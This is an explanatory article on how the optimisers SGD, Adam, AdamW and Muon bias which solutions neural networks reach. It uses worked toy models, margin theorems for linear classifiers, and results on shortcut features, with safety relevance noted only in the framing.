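# Why the inductive biases of SGD and Adam are poorly understood, and why that matters for AI safety

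## Training a neural network as a random process

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a computer starts the parameters at random values, measures how badly the network fits a set of examples, and changes the parameters a little at a time to improve the fit. The rule for making those changes is called the optimiser. Two of the best-known optimisers are stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam.

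A large network can usually fit its training data in many different ways, and the optimiser helps determine which one training produces. A learning procedure's inductive bias is its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Researchers only partly understand how SGD and Adam contribute to this bias. This matters for AI safety because two models that fit the training data equally well can behave differently in situations outside it.

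### Parameters, loss and gradient

A network with parameters $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ computes an output $f_w(x)$ from an input $x$. The loss $L(w)$ measures how badly the outputs match the correct answers, averaged over the training examples. For a single example with target $y$, a common choice is half the squared error, $(f_w(x) - y)^2/2$. Language models usually have a different loss, based on the probability the model gives to the actual next word, but training lowers it in the same way.

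The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ contains, for each of the $n$ parameters, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A minimiser is a setting of $w$ at which no small change lowers the loss.

Calculating the gradient on all the data at every step would take too much compute, so the training program draws a small random sample, called a minibatch, and calculates the gradient on that. The result equals the full gradient plus a random error, called minibatch noise. This noise averages to zero, and its variance is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the minibatch.

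### The update rules

Let $w_0$ be the random starting point and let $g_t$ be the minibatch gradient at $w_{t-1}$, the parameters just before step $t$. SGD is then one line:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

Most practical versions add momentum. In the form that Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give for it, the program keeps a running sum $m_t$ of past gradients, starting from $m_0 = 0$, and moves along that sum:

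$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, m_t$$

The constant $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, and a gradient from $k$ steps ago has weight $\beta^k$. With $\beta = 0.9$, a constant gradient eventually produces steps ten times as large as those of plain SGD. Gradient components that keep changing sign mostly cancel, so momentum also filters out some minibatch noise.

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined it by these equations, in which all operations act on each parameter separately:

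$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad s_t = \beta_2 s_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat s_t = \frac{s_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat s_t} + \epsilon}$$

The first average, $m_t$, acts as momentum. The second, $s_t$, tracks the recent squared size of the gradient, and dividing by its square root puts the updates to all parameters on a similar scale. Kingma and Ba suggest $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. At the first step, $m_1$ is only a tenth of the gradient and $s_1$ a thousandth of its square, and the correction restores both to full size. Without it, the first step would be about three times too long.

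Because of this division, if every gradient became a hundred times larger, Adam would move almost exactly as far as before, while SGD would move a hundred times as far. Under Adam, a parameter whose gradient keeps a steady sign and size moves by about $\eta$ per step. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $\hat m_t$ stays small while $\hat s_t$ does not, and the parameter hardly moves.

AdamW adds weight decay, a steady pull of all parameters towards zero:

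$$w_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat s_t} + \epsilon}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives $\lambda = 0.1$ as a typical value for language models. With $\eta = 0.001$, that shrinks each weight by one part in ten thousand per step. An older method added a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss. For SGD the two methods are the same up to a rescaling of $\lambda$. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that no choice of penalty strength makes them equivalent for adaptive optimisers like Adam. Adam also divides the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat s_t}$, so parameters with a history of large gradients shrink less. AdamW keeps the decay outside the division. According to Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, AdamW became the default optimiser in much of deep learning through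 its use in training transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### Why there are many minimisers

Fitting one training example exactly means satisfying one equation, $f_w(x_i) = y_i$. With more parameters than equations, the solutions are normally not isolated points. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) considers networks with smooth activation functions, $n$ parameters and $d$ examples, where $n > d$. It shows that the parameter settings with zero loss form a smooth surface of dimension $n - d$, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. The surface could in principle be empty, but Cooper also shows that solutions exist when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, for a suitable class of activation functions.

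At such a minimiser, the Hessian of $L$, its matrix of second derivatives, has $d$ positive eigenvalues and $n - d$ that are zero. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Directions with zero curvature are called degenerate, and here they run along the surface of solutions.

Two models small enough to work by hand illustrate this. Model A is a linear function with two weights, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trained on one example with features $(2, 1)$ and target 1. Its loss is $(2w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2/2$, so every point on the line $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$ is a minimiser. The Hessian of the loss has eigenvalues 5 and 0 everywhere, and the eigenvector for 0 is $(1, -2)$, which points along the line.

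Model B is a network with a single input and two weights in a row, $f(x) = uvx$, and loss $(uv - 1)^2/2$. Its minimisers are the points of the curve $uv = 1$. This is the smallest case of what the literature calls a scalar network, in which, as *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) notes, all global minimisers share the same product of weights. On the curve the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 1 \\ 1 & u^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

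and its eigenvalues are $0$ and $u^2 + v^2$. The sharpness therefore varies along the curve. It is 2 at $(1, 1)$, the lowest value possible, and grows without limit as one weight gets large and the other small.

Counting equations does not settle whether different solutions tie in language models. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the 410-million-parameter model in the Pythia suite, a family of open models built for research on training, was trained on 300 billion tokens (pieces of words). That is about 730 tokens per parameter, whereas Cooper's theorem requires more parameters than data. The theorem also requires a loss that can reach zero, which is impossible on real text because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. But solutions can tie for practical purposes without fitting the data exactly. In experiments on financial time series, where the signal is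 weak, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that different optimisers found different functions whose test losses were statistically indistinguishable. Large networks also have exact ties of another kind, which hold however much data there is.

### Different parameters and different functions

These ties come from symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that don't affect the function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list $w$ but not the function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. The common ReLU activation passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ also leaves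 the output unchanged. The attention layers of a transformer have a larger symmetry of the same sort, because one can multiply the query weights by an invertible matrix and compensate by changing the key weights.

Model B's minimisers differ only by the rescaling symmetry. Moving from $(u, v)$ to $(\alpha u, v/\alpha)$ keeps the product at 1, so every minimiser computes $f(x) = x$. Model A's minimisers all make the same prediction on the training example, but they compute different functions. Each has the form $(a, 1 - 2a)$ for some number $a$ and predicts $x_2 + a(x_1 - 2x_2)$, which depends on $a$ for every input except multiples of the training input.

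| Model | Minimiser | Output on the training input | Output on a new input | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0 at (0, 1) | 5 |
| A | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 at (0, 1) | 5 |
| A | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 at (0, 1) | 5 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 at x = 3 | 2 |
| B | (2, 0.5) | 1 | 3 at x = 3 | 4.25 |
| B | (10, 0.1) | 1 | 3 at x = 3 | 100.01 |

The choice of minimiser changes behaviour in Model A but not in Model B. The position on Model B's curve can still affect training, because the gradient is much steeper near $(10, 0.1)$ than near $(1, 1)$ and the next updates will differ. Real networks have both kinds of difference, those that change behaviour and those that don't. Two trained networks can have very different weights but compute nearly the same function, so the distance between their weights is a poor guide to how differently they will behave.

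Differences like Model A's also occur in ordinary networks. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a small neural network to seven data points, then sampled other parameter settings with minimal training loss. The sampled functions all pass through the seven points but differ elsewhere.

### Inductive bias and where it comes from

On the forum LessWrong, Quintin uses the term "inductive biases" for everything that makes a training process more likely to arrive at one sort of model than another. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as sources the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data, how text is split into tokens, regularisation and how people run the finished model. Four categories are enough for most purposes, and Model A can include each of them.

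The training data determine which solutions fit. Suppose Model A had a second example, with features $(1, 0)$ and target 0.5. Then only $(0.5, 0)$ would fit both examples, so inductive bias could not affect which fitting solution training finds.

A designer could reach the same point without new data by deleting $w_2$ from the model. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a restriction bias because it rules out the other solutions, and contrasts it with a soft bias, which only ranks them. The standard example of a restriction bias is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image.

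Explicit regularisation builds a preference into the objective. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to Model A's loss leaves a single minimiser, $(2, 1)/(5 + \lambda)$. For small $\lambda$, this is close to $(0.4, 0.2)$, the point on the line nearest to zero. The other points on the line are still possible but have a higher regularised loss, so this is a soft bias in Wilson's sense.

Without any of that, training could again end anywhere on the line, and the starting point and the update rule determine where it stops. Researchers often call the optimiser's effect on this outcome implicit bias. Interest in it grew out of a puzzle described in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022). Networks with more parameters than training examples often do well on new data even without explicit regularisation, so explicit regularisation cannot be the explanation. *Optimizers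 Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field has nonetheless judged optimisers mainly by speed. It attributes this to habits carried over from convex problems, where, in the paper's account, every optimiser reaches the same solution and only speed differs.

The four shares are not fully separate. AdamW's weight decay resembles explicit regularisation, but it is part of the update rule, and no fixed penalty of the usual form reproduces it. Architecture and optimiser also interact. Lavie and colleagues fitted curves with a fixed family of polynomials and varied only the scale of each polynomial, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. The scaling had no effect on the result when there were fewer polynomials than data points. When there were more, it changed the error on new data, because gradient descent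 favours features that need only small coefficients. The question of how much of a network's behaviour is due to the optimiser therefore has a clear answer only if we specify what is held fixed.

### The parameter distribution

A training run makes random choices at two main points, the starting parameters and the order in which the data arrive. A single number, the seed, fixes both. Once the seed is set, the update rules above contain no further chance, so $w_t$ is a definite function of the start and the minibatches up to step $t$:

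$$w_t = \Phi_t(w_0, B_1, \dots, B_t)$$

Here $B_i$ is the minibatch at step $i$, and $\Phi_t$ stands for $t$ applications of the update rule.

The parameter distribution $p(w, t)$ is the probability distribution of $w_t$ when the seed varies but the architecture, data, optimiser and all other settings stay the same. The probability of a region of parameter space is the fraction of runs, over very many seeds, that would be in that region at step $t$. At $t = 0$, $p(w, t)$ is the distribution from which the program draws the starting weights, which engineers know exactly because they chose it. Each step then changes the distribution, until at the last step it is the distribution of finished models. For momentum and Adam, $p(w, t)$ alone does not determine $p(w, t+1)$, because the next step also depends on the running averages.

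Every setting of $w$ computes some function, so $p(w, t)$ also gives a distribution over functions, and this second distribution is the one that describes behaviour. The two can look very different. If all runs of Model B reach zero loss, their parameters may be scattered along the curve $uv = 1$ while the distribution over functions has all its weight on $f(x) = x$. In Model A, different points on the line compute different functions, so runs scattered along it behave differently.

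*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) defines this distribution for finished language models and treats separately trained models as samples from it. The samples come from *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to the Pythia suite to give ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. We can learn almost nothing from ten samples about the shape of a distribution in 410 million dimensions, but we can estimate averages, such as how far two models from different seeds typically disagree about the next word. For its analyses, *Convergence and Divergence* used 4,662 tokens of text held out from training.

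## How the update rules of SGD and Adam select different solutions

SGD and Adam can reach different minimisers from the same data, architecture and starting parameters because they turn the same gradient into different steps. We can calculate the difference by hand in Models A and B. For larger models, we have theorems about linear classifiers and a few experiments on real networks.

### Model A: one line of solutions, several end points

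Model A's single training example has features $(2, 1)$, so the gradient of its loss is

$$\nabla L(w) = (2w_1 + w_2 - 1)\,(2, 1)$$

The factor in front is the prediction error. It shrinks during training, but the gradient always lies along $(2, 1)$. Gradient descent from $(0, 0)$ therefore moves straight along $(2, 1)$ until it meets the line of solutions at $(0.4, 0.2)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step halves the error, and the weights pass through $(0.2, 0.1)$, $(0.3, 0.15)$ and $(0.35, 0.175)$.

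The direction $(2, 1)$ is perpendicular to the line, so gradient descent has found the solution nearest to its start. When the start is zero, this is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm $\lVert w\rVert_2 = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$, here about 0.447. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general argument for linear models with more weights than examples and a loss like the squared error. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can only move from their start by combinations of those inputs, and exactly one solution that fits the data can be reached this way. The step size and the minibatches don't change the end point, provided the run reaches zero loss. Momentum doesn't change it either if the run starts from zero.

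Sign descent is a simplified Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient component:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(g_t)$$

Adam's equations reduce to this rule when $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$ are all zero, because $\hat m_t$ is then the current gradient and $\sqrt{\hat s_t}$ is its absolute value. When Model A's weights start at zero, both gradient components are negative, so both weights rise by $\eta$ at every step until they reach the line at $(1/3, 1/3)$. With a fixed $\eta$, the weights would then move back and forth across the line, so the step size has to shrink for them to settle.

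Adam with its usual moving averages reaches the same solution. All the gradients are multiples of $(2, 1)$, so $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat s_t}$ are too, and dividing $\hat m_t$ by $\sqrt{\hat s_t}$ componentwise gives two equal components. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, Adam therefore moves along the diagonal for any $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$.

The point $(1/3, 1/3)$ is the fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. Any fit satisfies

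$$1 = 2w_1 + w_2 \le 2|w_1| + |w_2| \le 3 \max(|w_1|, |w_2|)$$

so its largest weight is at least 1/3. The size of the largest weight is the max norm, $\lVert w\rVert_\infty$. On the new input $(0, 1)$, the solution from gradient descent predicts 0.2 and the one from Adam 0.33. The second feature was half as strong as the first in the training example. Gradient descent gives it half the weight, while Adam gives both features the same weight.

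Gunasekar and colleagues showed that, for squared error, steepest descent does not always find the fit that is smallest in the norm used to measure its steps. Steepest descent is a family of methods in which each step lowers the loss as fast as possible for its length. Measuring length in the Euclidean norm gives gradient descent, and measuring it in the max norm gives sign descent, up to the size of the step. In one of the paper's examples, which uses a norm with exponent 4/3, steepest descent misses the smallest-norm fit even when the steps are infinitely small.

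Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, interpolate between SGD and Adam by dividing the averaged gradient by $\hat s_t^{\,p}$, so that $p = 0$ gives SGD with momentum and $p = 1/2$ gives Adam. In Model A, the direction of travel becomes $(2^{1-2p}, 1)$, and $p = 1/4$ leads to about $(0.37, 0.26)$. When they varied $p$ and the learning rate in small networks and compared the runs at equal training loss, the effect of the learning rate largely disappeared, but $p$ made a lasting difference to how the updates were spread over the parameters. In an image classifier, $p$ also changed which training images had the highest loss.

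Engineers could choose an update rule based on the solutions it produces. Pascanu and colleagues discuss a rule that multiplies each gradient component by $|w_i|^\beta$, with $\beta > 0$, so that weights near zero hardly move. The rule is intended to produce a sparse network, in which most weights are close to zero. With $\beta = 1$ and very small steps from $(0.01, 0.01)$, it moves Model A's weights to about $(0.47, 0.07)$, close to the solution that ignores the second feature.

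| Update rule | Start | End point | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.20 |
| Halfway rule, p = 1/4 | (0, 0) | (0.37, 0.26) | 0.26 |
| Sign descent or Adam | (0, 0) | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 |
| Gradient times weight size | (0.01, 0.01) | (0.47, 0.07) | 0.07 |

### Model B: same function, different sharpness

Suppose training of Model B starts at $(2, 0.1)$, where the product $uv$ is 0.2 instead of the required 1. The easiest case is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as its steps become infinitely small. Larger steps change the path somewhat. The flow obeys

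$$\frac{du}{dt} = (1 - uv)\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = (1 - uv)\,u$$

Multiplying the first equation by $u$ and the second by $v$ makes the right-hand sides equal, so $u^2 - v^2$ stays constant, here at $4 - 0.01 = 3.99$. The only point with positive weights that satisfies both $u^2 - v^2 = 3.99$ and $uv = 1$ is about $(2.06, 0.49)$, where the sharpness $u^2 + v^2$ is 4.46.

Sign descent raises both weights equally, so it conserves $u - v = 1.9$ instead. It ends near $(2.33, 0.43)$, with sharpness 5.61. All of Model B's minimisers compute the same function, so the update rule affects the curvature at the solution but not the function learned.

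One might conclude that sign descent always leads to sharper minimisers. For positive starting weights $u_0$ and $v_0$, the final sharpness is

$$\text{gradient flow: } \sqrt{(u_0^2 - v_0^2)^2 + 4} \qquad\qquad \text{sign descent: } (u_0 - v_0)^2 + 2$$

If $u_0$ and $v_0$ differ, sign descent reaches a sharper minimum than gradient flow when $u_0 v_0 < 1$ and a flatter one when $u_0 v_0 > 1$. From $(3, 1)$, for example, gradient flow ends with sharpness 8.25 and sign descent with 6. Even in this tiny model, which method finds the flatter minimum depends on the starting point. In real training, minibatch noise also affects sharpness.

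### Margins in linear classification

The best-known theorems about implicit bias concern classification. Each example has a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and a linear classifier uses the sign of the score $w \cdot x_i$ as its prediction. The usual loss for one example is the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y_i w \cdot x_i})$, a two-class version of the loss used to train language models.

Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some $w$ classifies every example correctly. Doubling that $w$ then lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimiser and the weights grow for as long as training continues. Only their direction affects the classifier's decisions. To compare directions, researchers use the margin, the lowest score on the training set relative to the size of the weights:

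$$\gamma(w) = \min_i \frac{y_i\, w \cdot x_i}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The direction with the largest margin can depend on which norm is in the denominator. If we treat Model A's example as a positive example, the Euclidean margin is largest in the direction $(2, 1)$ and the max-norm margin is largest in the direction $(1, 1)$. These two classifiers agree on the training example but disagree on the input $(-1, 1.5)$, where their scores are $-0.5$ and $+0.5$.

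Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent tends to the largest Euclidean margin. They assume separable data, a linear model, gradients on the full dataset, a fixed step size below a certain threshold, and a smooth decreasing loss whose slope fades exponentially. The starting point can be anything. Under these conditions

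$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$.

This result holds because the slope of the loss shrinks exponentially as an example's score grows. An example with score 5 contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-5}$, and one with score 10 in proportion to $e^{-10}$, about 150 times less. As the weights grow, the examples with the lowest scores dominate the gradient. The weights end up as a positive combination of those examples alone, which is the condition that defines the solution with the largest Euclidean margin.

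However, this convergence is very slow. The loss falls like $1/t$, but for almost all datasets the error in the direction falls only like $1/\log t$. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. A classifier can therefore keep changing long after it has fitted all the training data.

Adam converges to a different direction. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved that Adam's max-norm margin approaches the largest possible value. The proof again assumes a linear model, separable data and full-batch gradients. It also requires $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$, step sizes that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, a starting gradient with no zero components, and $\epsilon = 0$. With step sizes proportional to $t^{-a}$ and $a < 1$, the margin approaches its limit at a polynomial rate. At $a = 2/3$, the gap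 between the margin and its limit is at most of order $t^{-1/3} \log t$.

The last of those conditions is important because $\epsilon$ is small but positive in practice, and gradients on separable data shrink towards zero. Once the gradients are far below $\epsilon$, the denominator $\sqrt{\hat s_t} + \epsilon$ is nearly the same for every parameter, so Adam behaves like gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues recount that an earlier proof, which included $\epsilon$, found that Adam reaches the largest Euclidean margin. They left $\epsilon$ out because engineers seldom train long enough for it to dominate.

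Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how both results can hold for the same run. They studied full-batch Adam with a small fixed $\epsilon$ and step sizes proportional to $t^{-a}$. For $a$ between 1/3 and 1, the updates turn from sign-like to gradient-like after a number of steps of order

$$\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

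At that moment the classifier still nearly maximises the max-norm margin, because it has grown only through sign-like steps. Unless the same direction maximises both margins, the number of steps needed to approach the largest Euclidean margin grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $a = 1/2$, the formula above gives about 340 steps before the updates change, up to an unknown constant, while $1/\epsilon$ is a hundred million. The difference is even larger when $a = 1$, because the number of steps before the updates change grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$ and the number before the classifier changes grows exponentially.

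So the theorem that best describes an Adam run depends on when the run stops. Fan and Szepesvári also show that the late change of direction can improve or worsen performance on new data, depending on the data.

### Why Adam is harder to analyse than SGD

All these proofs for Adam are more complicated and more restricted than those for gradient descent. One reason is that Adam's steps depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the axes of parameter space changes the path Adam follows but not the path gradient descent follows.

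Suppose an engineer describes Model A by $a = (w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $b = (w_1 - w_2)/\sqrt 2$ instead of $w_1$ and $w_2$. The model can still compute the same functions, with the same losses. Its prediction on the training example is now $(3a + b)/\sqrt 2$, and sign descent from zero raises $a$ and $b$ equally. When $a = b$, the old weight $w_2$ is zero, so sign descent ends at $(0.5, 0)$ in the old coordinates. The model then predicts 0 on the input $(0, 1)$, compared with 0.33 when sign descent used the old coordinates. Gradient descent moves along $(3, 1)$ in the new coordinates, which is $(2, 1)$ in the old ones, so it still ends at $(0.4, 0.2)$ in the old coordinates.

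This also explains why the simple proof for gradient descent does not apply to Adam. If the weights start as a linear combination of the training inputs, they remain one after any number of gradient descent steps. Adam divides each component of its update by a different number, and the result is generally not a linear combination of the inputs, so the weights can stop being one.

Adam is also hard to analyse because its step depends on past gradients. A parameter whose gradient has always been 0.01 moves by $\eta$ per step. Another parameter may have the same gradient now but have had a gradient of 1 until a thousand steps ago. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, its average squared gradient has only fallen from 1 to about 0.37, so it moves by about $0.016\,\eta$. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, write that this dependence on the full gradient history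 makes Adam's long-run behaviour "largely intractable" to analyse directly. Their proofs use an approximation that depends only on the current weights.

Their main result is that Adam's bias can also change with the batch size. For example, suppose two training examples have gradients $(3, 3)$ and $(1, -1)$ at the current weights. The full-batch gradient is their average, $(2, 1)$. If this gradient is steady, full-batch Adam divides each coordinate by its own size and moves along $(1, 1)$. If Adam instead takes one example at a time, the average squared gradient is $(9 + 1)/2 = 5$ in both coordinates. Adam then divides both coordinates by the same number, and over a pass through the data it moves along $(2, 1)$, as gradient descent would.

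Baek and colleagues proved that this can determine the final classifier. They studied datasets where each example's features all have the same absolute value, such as $(2, 2, 2, -2)$ and $(3, 3, -3, -3)$. On such data, Adam with one example per step tends toward the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, if the loss goes to zero and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Full-batch Adam on the same data tends toward the classifier with the largest max-norm margin.

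For other datasets, a simplified version of Adam with $\beta_2$ close to 1 maximises a margin in a norm that depends on the data, assuming that its direction converges. In an experiment with ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam with a batch size of 1 ended closer to the Euclidean solution than to the max-norm one.

In this setting, SGD tends to the largest Euclidean margin at every batch size, according to an earlier proof, which Baek and colleagues cite. Baek and colleagues themselves proved that Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged gradient, keeps its max-norm bias at every batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1. Adam's dependence on batch size therefore comes from its separate average of squared gradients. The proofs for Adam cover only batches of one example and batches of the whole dataset, while practical training uses sizes in between.

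### AdamW, Muon and Shampoo

Weight decay also changes Adam's bias. In Model A, Adam moves both weights by the same amount, so without weight decay the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its starting value. AdamW's decay shrinks this difference by the factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps. AdamW therefore drifts along the line of solutions towards $(1/3, 1/3)$ from any starting point.

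Xie and Li's general theorem in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) shows that AdamW can only converge to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a limit on the max norm of the weights. The limit comes from weight decay. When AdamW comes to rest, the weight decay term $\lambda w$ must cancel the normalised gradient step. Once the gradient has settled, each component of that step has magnitude at most 1, so no weight can be larger than $1/\lambda$ in magnitude. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is 10.

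This rules out some solutions but often leaves many. In Model A, every solution with both weights between $-10$ and 10 satisfies it, but the calculation above shows that AdamW goes to one particular point. The theorem also doesn't establish that AdamW converges.

Both SGD and Adam treat a network's weights as one long list. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024 as an optimiser that uses the fact that the weights of a layer form a matrix. *Same Error, Different Function*, the study of financial forecasts, describes its update as "orthogonalized matrix-valued momentum". In its simplest form, Muon keeps a running sum $M_t$ of a layer's gradient matrices, finds its singular value decomposition, and drops the singular values:

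$$M_t = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, U V^\top$$

The singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how strongly $M_t$ acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Replacing them all by 1 makes the step equally large in each direction. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

with singular values 3 and 1. Gradient descent moves three times as far in the stronger direction as in the weaker one. Sign descent replaces every entry by 1, and the resulting matrix has singular values 2 and 0, so it moves only in the stronger direction. Muon's step is the identity matrix, which has singular values 1 and 1.

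Muon's bias is related to the spectral norm, the largest singular value of a matrix. Without momentum, its step is the steepest descent step under the spectral norm, just as sign descent is under the max norm. For a single linear equation on a weight matrix, the argument for Model A carries over, so Muon started from zero reaches the fit with the smallest spectral norm. For several equations with squared error, the warning from Gunasekar and colleagues about other norms applies. Xie and Li point out that adding weight decay to a normalised steepest descent method keeps the weights within a limit in the corresponding norm, which for Muon is the spectral norm.

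The toy models show how much Muon's behaviour depends on the shape of a layer. Model A's weights form a matrix with one row, which has only one singular value, so Muon changes the length of the step but not its direction. It ends at $(0.4, 0.2)$, like gradient descent. In Model B each layer is a single number, so normalising its update leaves only the sign. If we ignore momentum, Muon is then the same as sign descent and ends at $(2.33, 0.43)$.

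Shampoo is an older optimiser based on a similar idea. It multiplies a layer's gradient $G$ on both sides by matrices built from running sums of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$. If we keep only the current gradient in those sums, the step becomes $UV^\top$, which is Muon's step without momentum. Pascanu and colleagues describe Shampoo as an efficient "non-diagonal counterpart of Adam". Adam rescales every weight separately, whereas Shampoo's matrices also account for correlations between weights.

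### Spurious features in real networks

In Model A, Adam gives the weaker feature more weight than gradient descent does. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in neural networks. It starts from simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained with SGD to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label.

They first analysed a small network with one hidden layer on artificial two-dimensional data. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes is bent, but a straight vertical one does nearly as well. In their proof, gradient descent with infinitely small steps aligns all the neurons with the horizontal axis, which gives the straight boundary. Sign descent takes full-sized steps along the vertical axis even where the gradient is small,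 so the network also uses vertical position and learns a bent boundary.

The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss, and these conditions are far from practice. In an experiment with 5,000 samples and the usual classification loss, the two optimisers still produced boundaries of different shapes, but Adam's accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher. When Vasudeva and colleagues repeated this with minibatches of 50, Adam's boundary was less bent than with full batches. This is consistent with Baek and colleagues' finding that small batches can reduce the difference between Adam and SGD.

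The difference was larger when they added a misleading shortcut to the data. They trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, with a red patch on every zero and a green one on every other digit. When they swapped the colours for the test, accuracy was 66.6 per cent with SGD and 86 per cent with Adam. The SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5 per cent of test images and the Adam network on 84 per cent, which suggests that SGD had learned the simpler rule.

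Larger experiments used datasets in which the shortcut usually but not always predicts the label. In the Dominoes dataset, each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The photograph determines the label, and the digit usually matches it. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the shortcut is the background. In CelebA, the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, the label is how two sentences relate and the shortcut is negation words. In CivilComments, the label is whether a comment is toxic and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The table gives accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is usually one in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer. The Dominoes figures are averages over five seeds and the others over four runs.

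| Dataset | Network | SGD, % | Adam, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes, digit matches 95% of the time | ResNet-18 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 14.2 ± 3.2 |
| Dominoes, digit matches 99% of the time | ResNet-18 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | BERT | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | BERT | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

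Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that Adam is more robust to shortcuts. The two text datasets and the easier version of Dominoes support this, but the differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are within the spread between runs. With a 99 per cent match in Dominoes, both networks failed almost completely. But when the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, the Adam network reached 71 per cent and the SGD network 60 per cent. The Adam network had apparently learned more about the photographs than it used in its predictions.

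Another possible explanation for the text results is that SGD simply trained BERT less well, since on CivilComments it was also 11 points behind in accuracy averaged over all groups. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the researchers also tuned Adam more than SGD, trying four combinations of learning rate and weight decay for Adam but taking a single setting for SGD from earlier work.

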